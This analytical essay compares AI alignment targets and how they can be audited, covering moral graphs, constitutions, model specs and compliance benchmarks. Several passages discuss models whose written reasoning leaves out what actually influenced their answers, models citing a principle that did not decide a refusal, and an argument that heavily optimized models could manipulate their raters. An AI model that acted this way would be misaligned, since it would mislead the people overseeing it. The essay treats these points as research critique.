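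A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose answer A is more polite, while answer B is more accurate and shorter. A majority of the three principles favors B, but if politeness has best predicted past choices, a rule that follows the best predictor favors A. When Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model acting as judge and to a simple majority vote, the two picked the same answer only 73% of the time, or 78% with the improved principles. The result also depended on which model applied each principle, since different models agreed 73% of the time about which answer a principle favored, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time.

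This finding also applies to constitutions that developers write themselves. Constitutional AI uses a language model to apply the principles, so an auditor who has the text but not the model has only part of the rule that decided which answers to reward.

Other researchers are trying to find better principles. According to Clifford and colleagues, Movva and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which find recurring features in a model's internal data, and Kingslin and colleagues make simulated personas debate the principles. Both approaches still need some way to combine the principles. A company could instead ask labelers for their reasons as they choose, as OpenAI did in its 2025 consultation. People may still rationalize their choices, but at least the explanation comes from the person who made the choice.

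### What the makers of written principles publish

Collective Constitutional AI is unusually well documented. Huang and colleagues released the anonymized public input and the code they used to build the constitution, and they published both constitutions and their list of merged statements. An outsider can therefore recalculate the consensus scores and check whether the right statements passed the cut-off.

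The manual edits are harder to check. Moderators removed some statements and rewrote unclear ones, so that "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." The team also merged a statement calling for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one about providing information honestly, producing a principle that calls for answering in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner. Each original statement had a consensus score, but nobody voted on the combined sentence. This change is mild, and the team says it tried to alter the wording as little as possible. But merging could also join two statements with different supporters into a principle that neither group would have approved.

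An auditor working forward from the participants' statements would have to read the 852 that moderators dropped and check the reason for each. The auditor couldn't use the data for the last step of the provenance test, showing participants the final text, because the participants are kept anonymous for their protection.

When company staff write a constitution, readers can learn little about its provenance. They can't tell from the credits who argued for which passage or what the drafts left out. Anthropic's text has one advantage over a bare list in that it explains why Anthropic wants certain behavior. Anthropic gives these reasons because it thinks models need to understand them, and human readers can examine them too.

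According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post on the research blog of the think tank GovAI, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published model specifications. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may be able to inspect a text that the public can't. But Chan warns that a company is unlikely to write down an objectionable aim, such as a secret loyalty built into the model. Tracing every sentence of a published text to its author wouldn't reveal such an aim.

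### Whether models follow their specifications

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 check whether models comply with published specifications. In the earliest, *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) applied what they regard as a minimum standard, that a company's model should follow the company's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2,360 in total. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's figure may not mean much, because its document was a set of rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

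OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test whether models follow 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The compliant reply is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

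| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The grader was also the highest-scoring model, so it may have favored its own way of answering, although each prompt came with a short rubric that researchers had checked. Older models had a disadvantage because OpenAI revised the Model Spec after training them. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also say the prompts cover everyday situations, not attempts to trick the model.

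Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used harder prompts. For each rule, they wrote a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a message that pressures the model to break the rule. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec that applied to it. Two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The Claude figures may also rest on very few rules, since one failure in eleven would give 9.1%.

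GPT-4o's results in the two studies are compatible, since Rhodes and Singer's figure covers only the strictest rules and includes prompts that push the model to break them. But the results show that a compliance rate means little without the prompts used to measure it, because different prompts can produce a reassuring or an alarming rate for the same model and document.

The choice of judge matters about as much. When Rhodes and Singer graded the same stored answers with judges from three companies, one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In SpecEval, the gap between Anthropic and Google was less than 0.18. The order of the models stayed the same under every judge, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores.

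Judges can also follow the wording of a specification too closely. A clause in the Model Spec tells the assistant to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In SpecEval, judges found that models violated this clause when they explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR would prevent the harm. In such cases a low score exposes a flaw in the target, and training a model to raise the score would make the model more dangerous.

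Many rules can't be tested this way. Rhodes and Singer extracted 572 rules from the two companies' documents, and a panel of models judged that 68% applied to something an assistant does in a single reply or action. The researchers then dropped 87 of those because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, which left about 300, or roughly half of the original rules.

### Compliance without influence

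We can't tell from these compliance rates whether the document caused the behavior. In SpecEval, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Rhodes and Singer included models from companies unrelated to either document to estimate how difficult each document was to follow. After adjusting for that difficulty, they couldn't tell whether a company's models had any advantage on its own document. Much of each document may describe what any well-behaved assistant would do, so models could comply without having learned from it.

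A better test uses situations where the document requires unusual behavior. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models), describes such a test. An investigator model receives 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to differ from what a generically well-behaved model would do. It then builds scenarios that force the model under test to choose between following the constitution and behaving generically. A grader scores each conversation from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, with 0 for competent but unremarkable behavior.

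The most direct evidence of influence comes from Huang and colleagues' two models, which differed only in their constitutions, so the difference in social bias must come from the text or from chance. But the experiment can't show which sentence was responsible. The largest improvement was in bias about disability, and the public's constitution contains a principle about accessibility. To confirm the connection, the team would have to train a third model without that principle and see whether the improvement disappeared.

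A model's answer is becoming harder to trace to a sentence in its alignment target as training methods change. Anthropic reports that training on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behavior even in situations unlike the training material. This helps generalization, but an auditor can hardly tell which passage of the constitution a story taught the model. Anthropic deliberately accepts some loss of auditability. It acknowledges that specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and uses them for a few high-stakes behaviors, but mostly prefers to cultivate judgment.

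### When a model cites a principle

Asking the model to explain its answers would be a much easier way to audit it. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a model will give clear reasons that refer to its target, so that users can see how it reached its answers. But a model produces its explanation as it does all its text, by predicting what should come next, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what determined the answer.

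Huang and colleagues showed both models a principle found only in the public's constitution, about avoiding information without high confidence in its validity. The model trained on that constitution agreed that accuracy should be a high priority, while the other said it didn't have principles in that sense. This shows that training changed how the model talks about accuracy, but not that the model withholds doubtful claims when a user asks about a medicine.

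*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. An auditor could apply the same method to an alignment target by adding a principle to a model's instructions, finding the answers it changes, and counting how many of the explanations mention it.

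An explanation can also mislead by naming a principle that made no difference. A model might refuse a request because of a separate safety filter and then cite honesty or care for the user. If the model still refuses after an auditor removes the cited principle, the refusal didn't depend on it. The results from Clifford and colleagues suggest that an auditor would find this hard to notice just by reading the explanation. A list of principles often supports either of two answers, depending on how the principles are combined, so a model can usually find one to cite for whichever answer it gives.

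### Retrieved cards and trained models

The 2024 paper's example of auditability avoids much of this difficulty. In the Ritalin conversation, GPT-4 had no training on the moral graph and worked from cards fetched into its prompt, so anyone reading the log can see which card it had at each point. An auditor can test whether a card mattered by deleting it and asking for the answer again. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't publish such a test, so the example shows which card the model had but not what difference it made.

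Training removes this convenience. Suppose a developer rates 100,000 answers against the 85 cards and trains a model on the ratings. Each rating adjusts the same numbers inside the model, and the finished model doesn't look up a card when it answers. To measure the influence of "Igniting Curiosity", the developer would have to discard the ratings based on that card and train again. Doing this for every card would take 85 training runs. The labels that WiseLLama-8B attaches to its answers don't solve this, because the model learned to write them, so they need the same checks as any other stated reason.

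The definition of an alignment target refers to training, so the system the paper uses to demonstrate auditability doesn't use the moral graph as an alignment target. A company could keep the cards in the prompt permanently, whether or not it also trained on them, but it would pay for the extra text in every conversation, and the model might still ignore a card. A company could do the same with a constitution or a Polis list by fetching the relevant principles, so this kind of traceability isn't special to the moral graph.

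An auditor would then have to confirm that the published cards are the ones the company uses. Chan gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorized change to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. He suggests that hardware could sign a statement that the prompt in use matches the published one. This might slow the model down, and companies may hesitate to adopt it unless their competitors do too.

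## Whether the criteria were chosen to favor the moral graph

Edelman and Klingefjord designed the moral graph and, with Lowe, wrote the six criteria they used to judge it. They concluded that it was promising on all six and that every existing proposal fell short on at least one. A good method would get that result, but so would an ordinary method judged by criteria chosen to suit it. The dates of the institute's publications help distinguish between these explanations.

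### The order of events

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* announced values cards and the moral graph on 29 August 2023 and traced the interview method to a decade of earlier research. It also named four areas where a new process would have to outperform RLHF and Constitutional AI. In October, the institute reported on its trial and gave a different list of the moral graph's advantages.

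Klingefjord listed all six criteria in his funding proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. He described them as the argument of a paper the team was still writing, and said he believed the institute's approach would meet them. The site shows only roughly how long ago each donation arrived, but the donations and the proposal's text date it between the trial and the paper, probably around the end of 2023.

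| Date | Publication | Qualities listed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2023 | Announcement of the method | Legitimacy, breadth, legibility, user experience |
| 24 October 2023 | Report on the trial | Safety, oversight, scalability, interpretability, legibility, robustness to conflict, robustness to manipulation |
| Probably around the end of 2023 | Funding proposal | The six criteria |
| 27 March 2024 | The 2024 paper | The six criteria |
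| 31 July 2025 | Announcement of a wider research program | Robustness against distortion, collective values, generalization |

The list of six therefore came after both the method and its first trial. But most of the criteria had appeared in an earlier form in the August post, before the institute had any results. The post describes four challenges that the institute says informed the method's design. Legibility became auditability, and breadth, which meant covering a huge number of situations, became granularity and generalization.

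In a footnote to the August post, the institute also wrote that it hoped its data would show that people often regard minority opinions as wiser than majority ones. It gave the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose values others would recognize as better than their own. The 2024 paper's result on "Informed Autonomy" tests that hope, and it deserves more credit than a pattern noticed afterwards because the institute stated the hope in advance.

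The change in the definition of scale is more suspicious. In October 2023, scale meant that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph while people checked its work. In the proposal it meant that more data would yield a better model, and in the paper it meant that more participants would yield wiser values. The paper's version can be tested without training a model, and the team had not trained one. There is an innocent explanation, since the paper is about targets and leaves training for later, but the change still removed the harder test.

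### Definitions that contain the method

Klingefjord and colleagues reject most rival ways of combining people's views before they present their criteria. They argue that values depend on context and that people improve their values over time, so a vote, an average or a search for consensus would select "the fat middle of wisdom". They set markets and bargaining aside because these rely on agreements among a few parties. That leaves only the Wikipedia-style process they favor. Readers who accept these arguments have already chosen something like a moral graph before they reach the criteria.

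The criteria repeat some of these premises. A scalable target has to yield "wiser" values, and the paper defines "wiser" by the relation that an arrow in the moral graph records. A Polis list has no arrows, so it can't become wiser in this sense, however much its advice improves. Granularity requires the detail to be in the target itself, not in the model. Under auditability, the paper's ideal target breaks down into parts such as "individual values and the contexts they apply in", which describes the moral graph. A constitution that explained its reasons in clear prose would fall short of that ideal even if every reader understood it.

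The criteria also overlap. Klingefjord and colleagues call auditability part of the solution to both legitimacy and robustness, and they defend granularity partly by arguing that nobody can audit a vague target. A target made of small, readable parts therefore gets credit for the same feature under several criteria. An evaluator who counted how many of the six a target satisfied would give that feature too much weight.

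A reader who commented on the August post questioned the idea behind the scale criterion, asking whether massive public processes had ever been shown to produce wisdom, and would rather have had wise elders guide the training. That reader would want a target to stay the same, or even get worse, as the crowd grew. Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that a moral graph lets people find the elders, but their criterion is supposed to test that claim.

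Most of these faults are in the criteria's wording. An evaluator can replace "wiser values" with guidance that independent judges prefer, and can ask whether outsiders can trace a reply to its source, without specifying what the parts must look like. The moral graph may still do well on the reworded criteria, but other alignment targets would have a fair chance too.

### What the list leaves out

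By definition, an alignment target must be something developers can turn into a training objective, but none of the six criteria covers whether training on the target works. This omission helps the moral graph more than any other target, because companies have already trained models on preference data and constitutions, and Huang and colleagues trained one on a list drawn from Polis.

User experience disappeared from the list of criteria after August 2023. The Meaning Alignment Institute had called it a challenge, because people like models that obey them and match their ideology, and a wise model sometimes wouldn't. Software developers would be even harder to please, because they want a reliable tool, and a model that handles one small step of a longer task can't see enough to judge what is at stake. The institute planned in October to test whether people preferred a model trained on the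 graph. It still didn't know by the time of the paper, and keeping user experience as a criterion would have made that gap obvious.

The criteria also omit the time and computing power a method requires, although Klingefjord and colleagues mention both among the limitations of their interviews. They write that large groups should want to update a target over time, but none of the six criteria covers how easily a target can be corrected. The institute planned to ask users who found a bad reply which value they wished the model had applied, and to use the answers in the next graph. That would take longer than editing a sentence in a constitution.

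The treatment of real conflict is a more serious gap. In August 2023 the institute wrote that its process was not meant for disputes that one side has to lose, and that it should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities". It expected such disputes to show up as loops in the graph, because each group would vote for its own value. The organizers would then delete the arrows and votes involved and leave the dispute to another procedure.

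But a loop won't necessarily form. Suppose 60% of participants belong to one group and 40% to another, and everyone approves only the stories that end in their own group's value. The story that ends in the majority's value passes with 60%, and the reverse story fails with 40%. The graph gains one arrow and no loop, so the minority loses without anyone noticing a conflict. The institute's October 2023 rule would have dropped that arrow because a substantial minority pointed the other way. The 2024 paper mentions only a majority.

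The August post also describes a trade-off within the method more openly than the paper does. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed an adjustable setting for how far to follow the arrows away from the values people had voted for directly. Raising it would favor wisdom over legitimacy. In the later paper's terms, legitimacy and scale can therefore conflict in the moral graph itself. An evaluator who knew this would ask how approval changes as the setting rises, which the 2023 trial didn't measure.

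### Reasons to trust the list

Several of the criteria are much older than the moral graph. Input and output legitimacy come from political science, and generalization is a standard concern in machine learning. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a 2020 framework by Raji and colleagues, for auditing algorithms inside companies, on how to hold companies accountable. The paper's criticism that constitutions miss too many cases comes from Chen and Zhang, who were developing a rival approach based on decided cases. Only the scale criterion, which the paper defines in an unusual way, is mainly the team's own.

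The authors also printed the full interview with the woman who would accept her card only for Christians, put the finished graph online, and listed model bias and untested training among the limitations. They say they hope others will build better processes. People who had chosen the criteria to favor their own method would be unlikely to publish so much that critics could use against it.

How Lowe came to the project is weaker evidence in the authors' favor. In a comment on the funding proposal, he wrote that he had spent many months looking for the best teams working on aligning AI with human values, and that he judged this team the best. He then gave $5,000 of the $5,550 that Klingefjord raised on the site. Lowe had already worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so he knew the main rival approach well. In the comment, he mentions the team's grounding in philosophy and social choice theory and its inspiring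 vision, but not comparing the approaches on fixed measures.

The institute also has an interest in the outcome. On its page *Our Tech*, it presents values cards and moral graphs as its technology and says they can make language models wise or moral according to a community. Klingefjord told a potential donor on Manifund that the institute was planning a for-profit spin-out, though he was probably discussing a later project on markets. None of this shows that the criteria are wrong, and most people who invent a method hope others will adopt it.

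### What readers on LessWrong thought

One of the authors posted the abstract and part of the discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title *New paper on aligning AI with human values*. One commenter thought the framing of the problem and the list of requirements were excellent, whether or not the technical solution worked out as well as hoped. The commenter was still partway through the paper, so the praise shows that the criteria appealed to someone outside the team but not that they had survived close study.

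Another commenter, who had finished the paper, raised a more useful objection. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their values cards come closer than goals or preferences do to what people really care about, and that a model trained on them is therefore less likely to over-optimize, or pursue a score so hard that the result no longer serves its purpose. The commenter replied that the format of the values doesn't make this less likely, because a model heavily optimized to produce text that people rated highly on a particular value would have an incentive to manipulate the raters.

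The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. A model that pursued them without limit might learn to flatter a child or invent amazing facts. The commenter argued that the demonstrations went well because a language model, trained on ordinary human writing, read the cards sensibly and pursued them only mildly. On this view, the format mainly determines how much of the reasoning people can read and how much remains in the model's unreadable common sense.

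Klingefjord and colleagues partly answer the concern about over-optimization. Each card applies only in certain contexts, and a conversation moves through many contexts, so no single value can dominate for long. But they concede that over-optimization could still happen within one context, and a long conversation with an anxious teenager might stay in one context throughout. Resistance to over-optimization is one of the missing criteria, and nobody has tested the moral graph on it.

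The objection also affects how much credit the graph should get on the existing criteria. Given almost any reasonable target, a language model's common sense could produce good replies to a particular parent or in an unfamiliar situation. The commenter wanted to know what happened to the results when the team varied the process in sensible ways, and thought the field would learn something from each attempt if a dozen groups worked on the problem independently.

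### Criteria drawn up by others

The six criteria can also be compared with other people's lists. Anthropic (2023) told policymakers that Collective Constitutional AI could work with broader groups or suit particular communities, could reveal blind spots in a model's design, and made the design more transparent. This list is as convenient for Anthropic as the six criteria are for the moral graph's creators. Both lists value transparency and wider participation, though Anthropic's point is that more people can take part, not that having more of them improves the values.

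Two other teams whose work the earlier sections described also chose measures that the 2024 paper lacks.

| Who chose the measures | In common with the six | Not among the six |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transparency | Fit with particular communities, discovery of blind spots |
| Konya and colleagues | Public approval | Approval in every segment, agreement with experts on what works |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Resistance to misreporting | Average welfare, a minimum for those who do worst |

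The recurring concerns are public acceptance, openness and resistance to manipulation, the political half of the six criteria. The moral graph would probably do well on openness. There is some evidence of approval in every segment, because the Meaning Alignment Institute reported that both Republicans and Democrats endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for, Republicans even more strongly. There are no figures for the graph's effect on welfare, and its rankings let participants vote strategically.

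Researchers on pluralistic alignment, who want AI to serve people with differing values, would add a requirement that the moral graph only partly meets. Some of them want a model to present the range of reasonable answers, and others want it to adapt to each user's outlook. The institute wanted one model that Republicans, Democrats and people around the world could all consider wise. A graph can leave a few conflicts to the model's discretion, but it normally selects one winning value for each context. An evaluator who hopes for agreement would count that as a strength, while one who wants to accommodate disagreement would not.

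Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's views into a collective decision, has the oldest list. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a fair method of ranking options should meet. One condition, unanimity, requires the group to rank X above Y if everybody prefers X to Y. Another, independence, requires the group's order of X and Y to depend only on how people compare those two. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet both conditions in every case, unless it always follows the same person's ranking.

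Klingefjord and colleagues reply to Arrow's theorem by arguing, following the economist Amartya Sen, that a method should collect more information than rankings. They say their arrows do this by recording how values fit together. That is a fair reply to the theorem, but the standard PageRank formula can still violate unanimity because it divides a card's rank among all the arrows that leave it.

The boy who refuses Ritalin illustrates the problem. In the earlier example, card Q (listening to the child) was wiser than P (following medical advice) and S (keeping the peace at school), and card R (helping the child and the doctor decide together) was wiser than Q. R won. Now add a card T, about helping the boy keep a record of how the drug makes him feel, and suppose every voter judges both R and T wiser than Q. With five cards:

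rank(P) = rank(S) = 0.15/5 = 0.03

rank(Q) = 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.081

rank(R) = rank(T) = 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.081/2 ≈ 0.064

Q now wins, although everyone agrees that two other cards are wiser. The example also violates independence, because R was ahead of Q until T was added. The trial's graph had 100 arrows but only 85 cards, so some cards must have had more than one arrow leaving them, though perhaps in different contexts.

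Preference data pass this test of unanimity, because an answer that every labeler prefers to another always gets the higher Borda count. They fail on independence, as the three-color example showed. The moral graph's problem is easy to fix by ruling out any card that people have judged less wise than another in the same context. But anyone who had started from Arrow's list would have found the problem at once, whereas none of the six criteria would lead an evaluator to check for it.

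### The institute's 2025 requirements

In July 2025 the institute's founders published a second list, this time with many academic co-authors, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). They argue that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough if the companies, markets and governments around them pursue something else. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. They set three requirements for representing values in ways that preserve them through these steps.

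The representation should resist distortion, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for friendship. It should also handle collective values and norms, such as trust within a community, which no individual can secure alone. Finally, it should generalize by recording the reasons behind values, so that they can guide decisions in new situations.

Edelman and colleagues find two existing approaches lacking. Preferences, which include RLHF data, mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and they leave out the reasons for a choice. A record of someone putting career before relationships doesn't show whether the person is ambitious or under pressure from others. Plain text, which includes constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, does not specify what a value is or how values relate. They recommend a third approach, "thick models of value", and their examples include the institute's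 values cards.

This comparison is less fair than the one in 2024. Edelman and colleagues define thick models as structured approaches that meet the three requirements, so thick models can't fail them. If someone found a constitution that met all three, it would count as a thick model, and plain text would still look inadequate. A table in the paper also illustrates preferences and plain text with harms, but thick models with a hoped-for benefit. The harms are users trapped in endless scrolling, for preferences, and moderation software that bans minorities for reclaiming slurs, for plain text. The benefit is an assistant that correctly understands that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy. The table does describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

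On the other hand, parts of the new list disadvantage the moral graph. Its requirement about collective values is a poor fit for a method that asks individuals what they personally attend to. Neighbors may all value a safe street, but a card about one person's watchfulness doesn't record the neighbors' understanding that everyone keeps watch. The list also drops legitimacy as a separate requirement, although that was the criterion with the best survey evidence for the moral graph. The change is partly because the 2025 paper covers institutions as well as models.

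The co-authors make the list somewhat more independent. There are more than thirty authors, and five of the eight core contributors come from universities. One of the others is Iason Gabriel, whose definition of values the 2024 paper had criticized as vague. But the three corresponding authors are the three people who wrote the 2024 paper, and several co-authors had commented on the institute's earlier drafts. Generalization and some form of robustness appear in both lists, although robustness meant resisting outsiders in the earlier list and means telling values apart from other signals in the later one.

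### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison would separate the people who choose the measures from the people who build the targets. The organizers should have no target of their own, which rules out the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic, although all three could advise. The test could run as follows:

1. The organizers publish the criteria, the measures and the size of difference that would matter before anyone builds a target. They include training results, cost, treatment of minorities and ease of correction.
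2. They choose 40 kinds of conversation, announce 20 and keep the rest secret until every target is finished.
3. Two separate teams build each of the four kinds of target, with advice from its supporters. Every team gets the same budget.
4. The organizers train copies of one model on the eight targets, with identical data and settings apart from the target. They train a ninth copy on a single sentence asking for wise answers, and leave a tenth without any target.
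5. People who had no part in building the targets compare replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Comparing the methods on an equal budget is fairer than comparing them with an equal number of participants, because it accounts for cost. At $15.50 an hour, with the token price assumed earlier, $20,000 would pay for about 4,700 moral graph interviews. If a Polis session took eight minutes, the same money would pay for about 9,700 sessions, so each interview would have to be worth about two people's Polis votes to justify its cost.

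Using two teams for each target answers the commenter who asked about varying the process. If models trained on the two moral graphs differed from each other as much as from a model trained on a constitution, the choice of team would matter as much as the choice of method.

If people prefer one model's replies 55% of the time, the organizers would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten models form 45 pairs, so they would need about 35,000 comparisons in total. At three minutes each and the same hourly rate, that would cost about $27,000, which a research grant could easily cover. Correcting for the 45 tests would somewhat raise the number of comparisons needed.

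Other criteria need separate trials. The organizers could give a team of attackers a fixed sum for each target and measure how far the attackers moved the result. They could give auditors a set of replies and time how long they take to trace each one to its source. Participants and people who had never heard of the project could rate the finished models on contested topics, and the organizers could report results separately for the least satisfied groups. The organizers should report each criterion separately, because any total depends on weights, and people who already know the scores can pick weights that make their favorite win.

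The model trained on a single sentence would be the most informative of the ten. If it did as well as the others in the 20 secret kinds of conversation, the commenter on LessWrong would be largely right that good replies come from the language model's common sense. Developers would then have little reason to prefer one target to another for the quality of its guidance, and would choose mainly by who had a say in the target, how hard it was to corrupt and whether anyone could check it.
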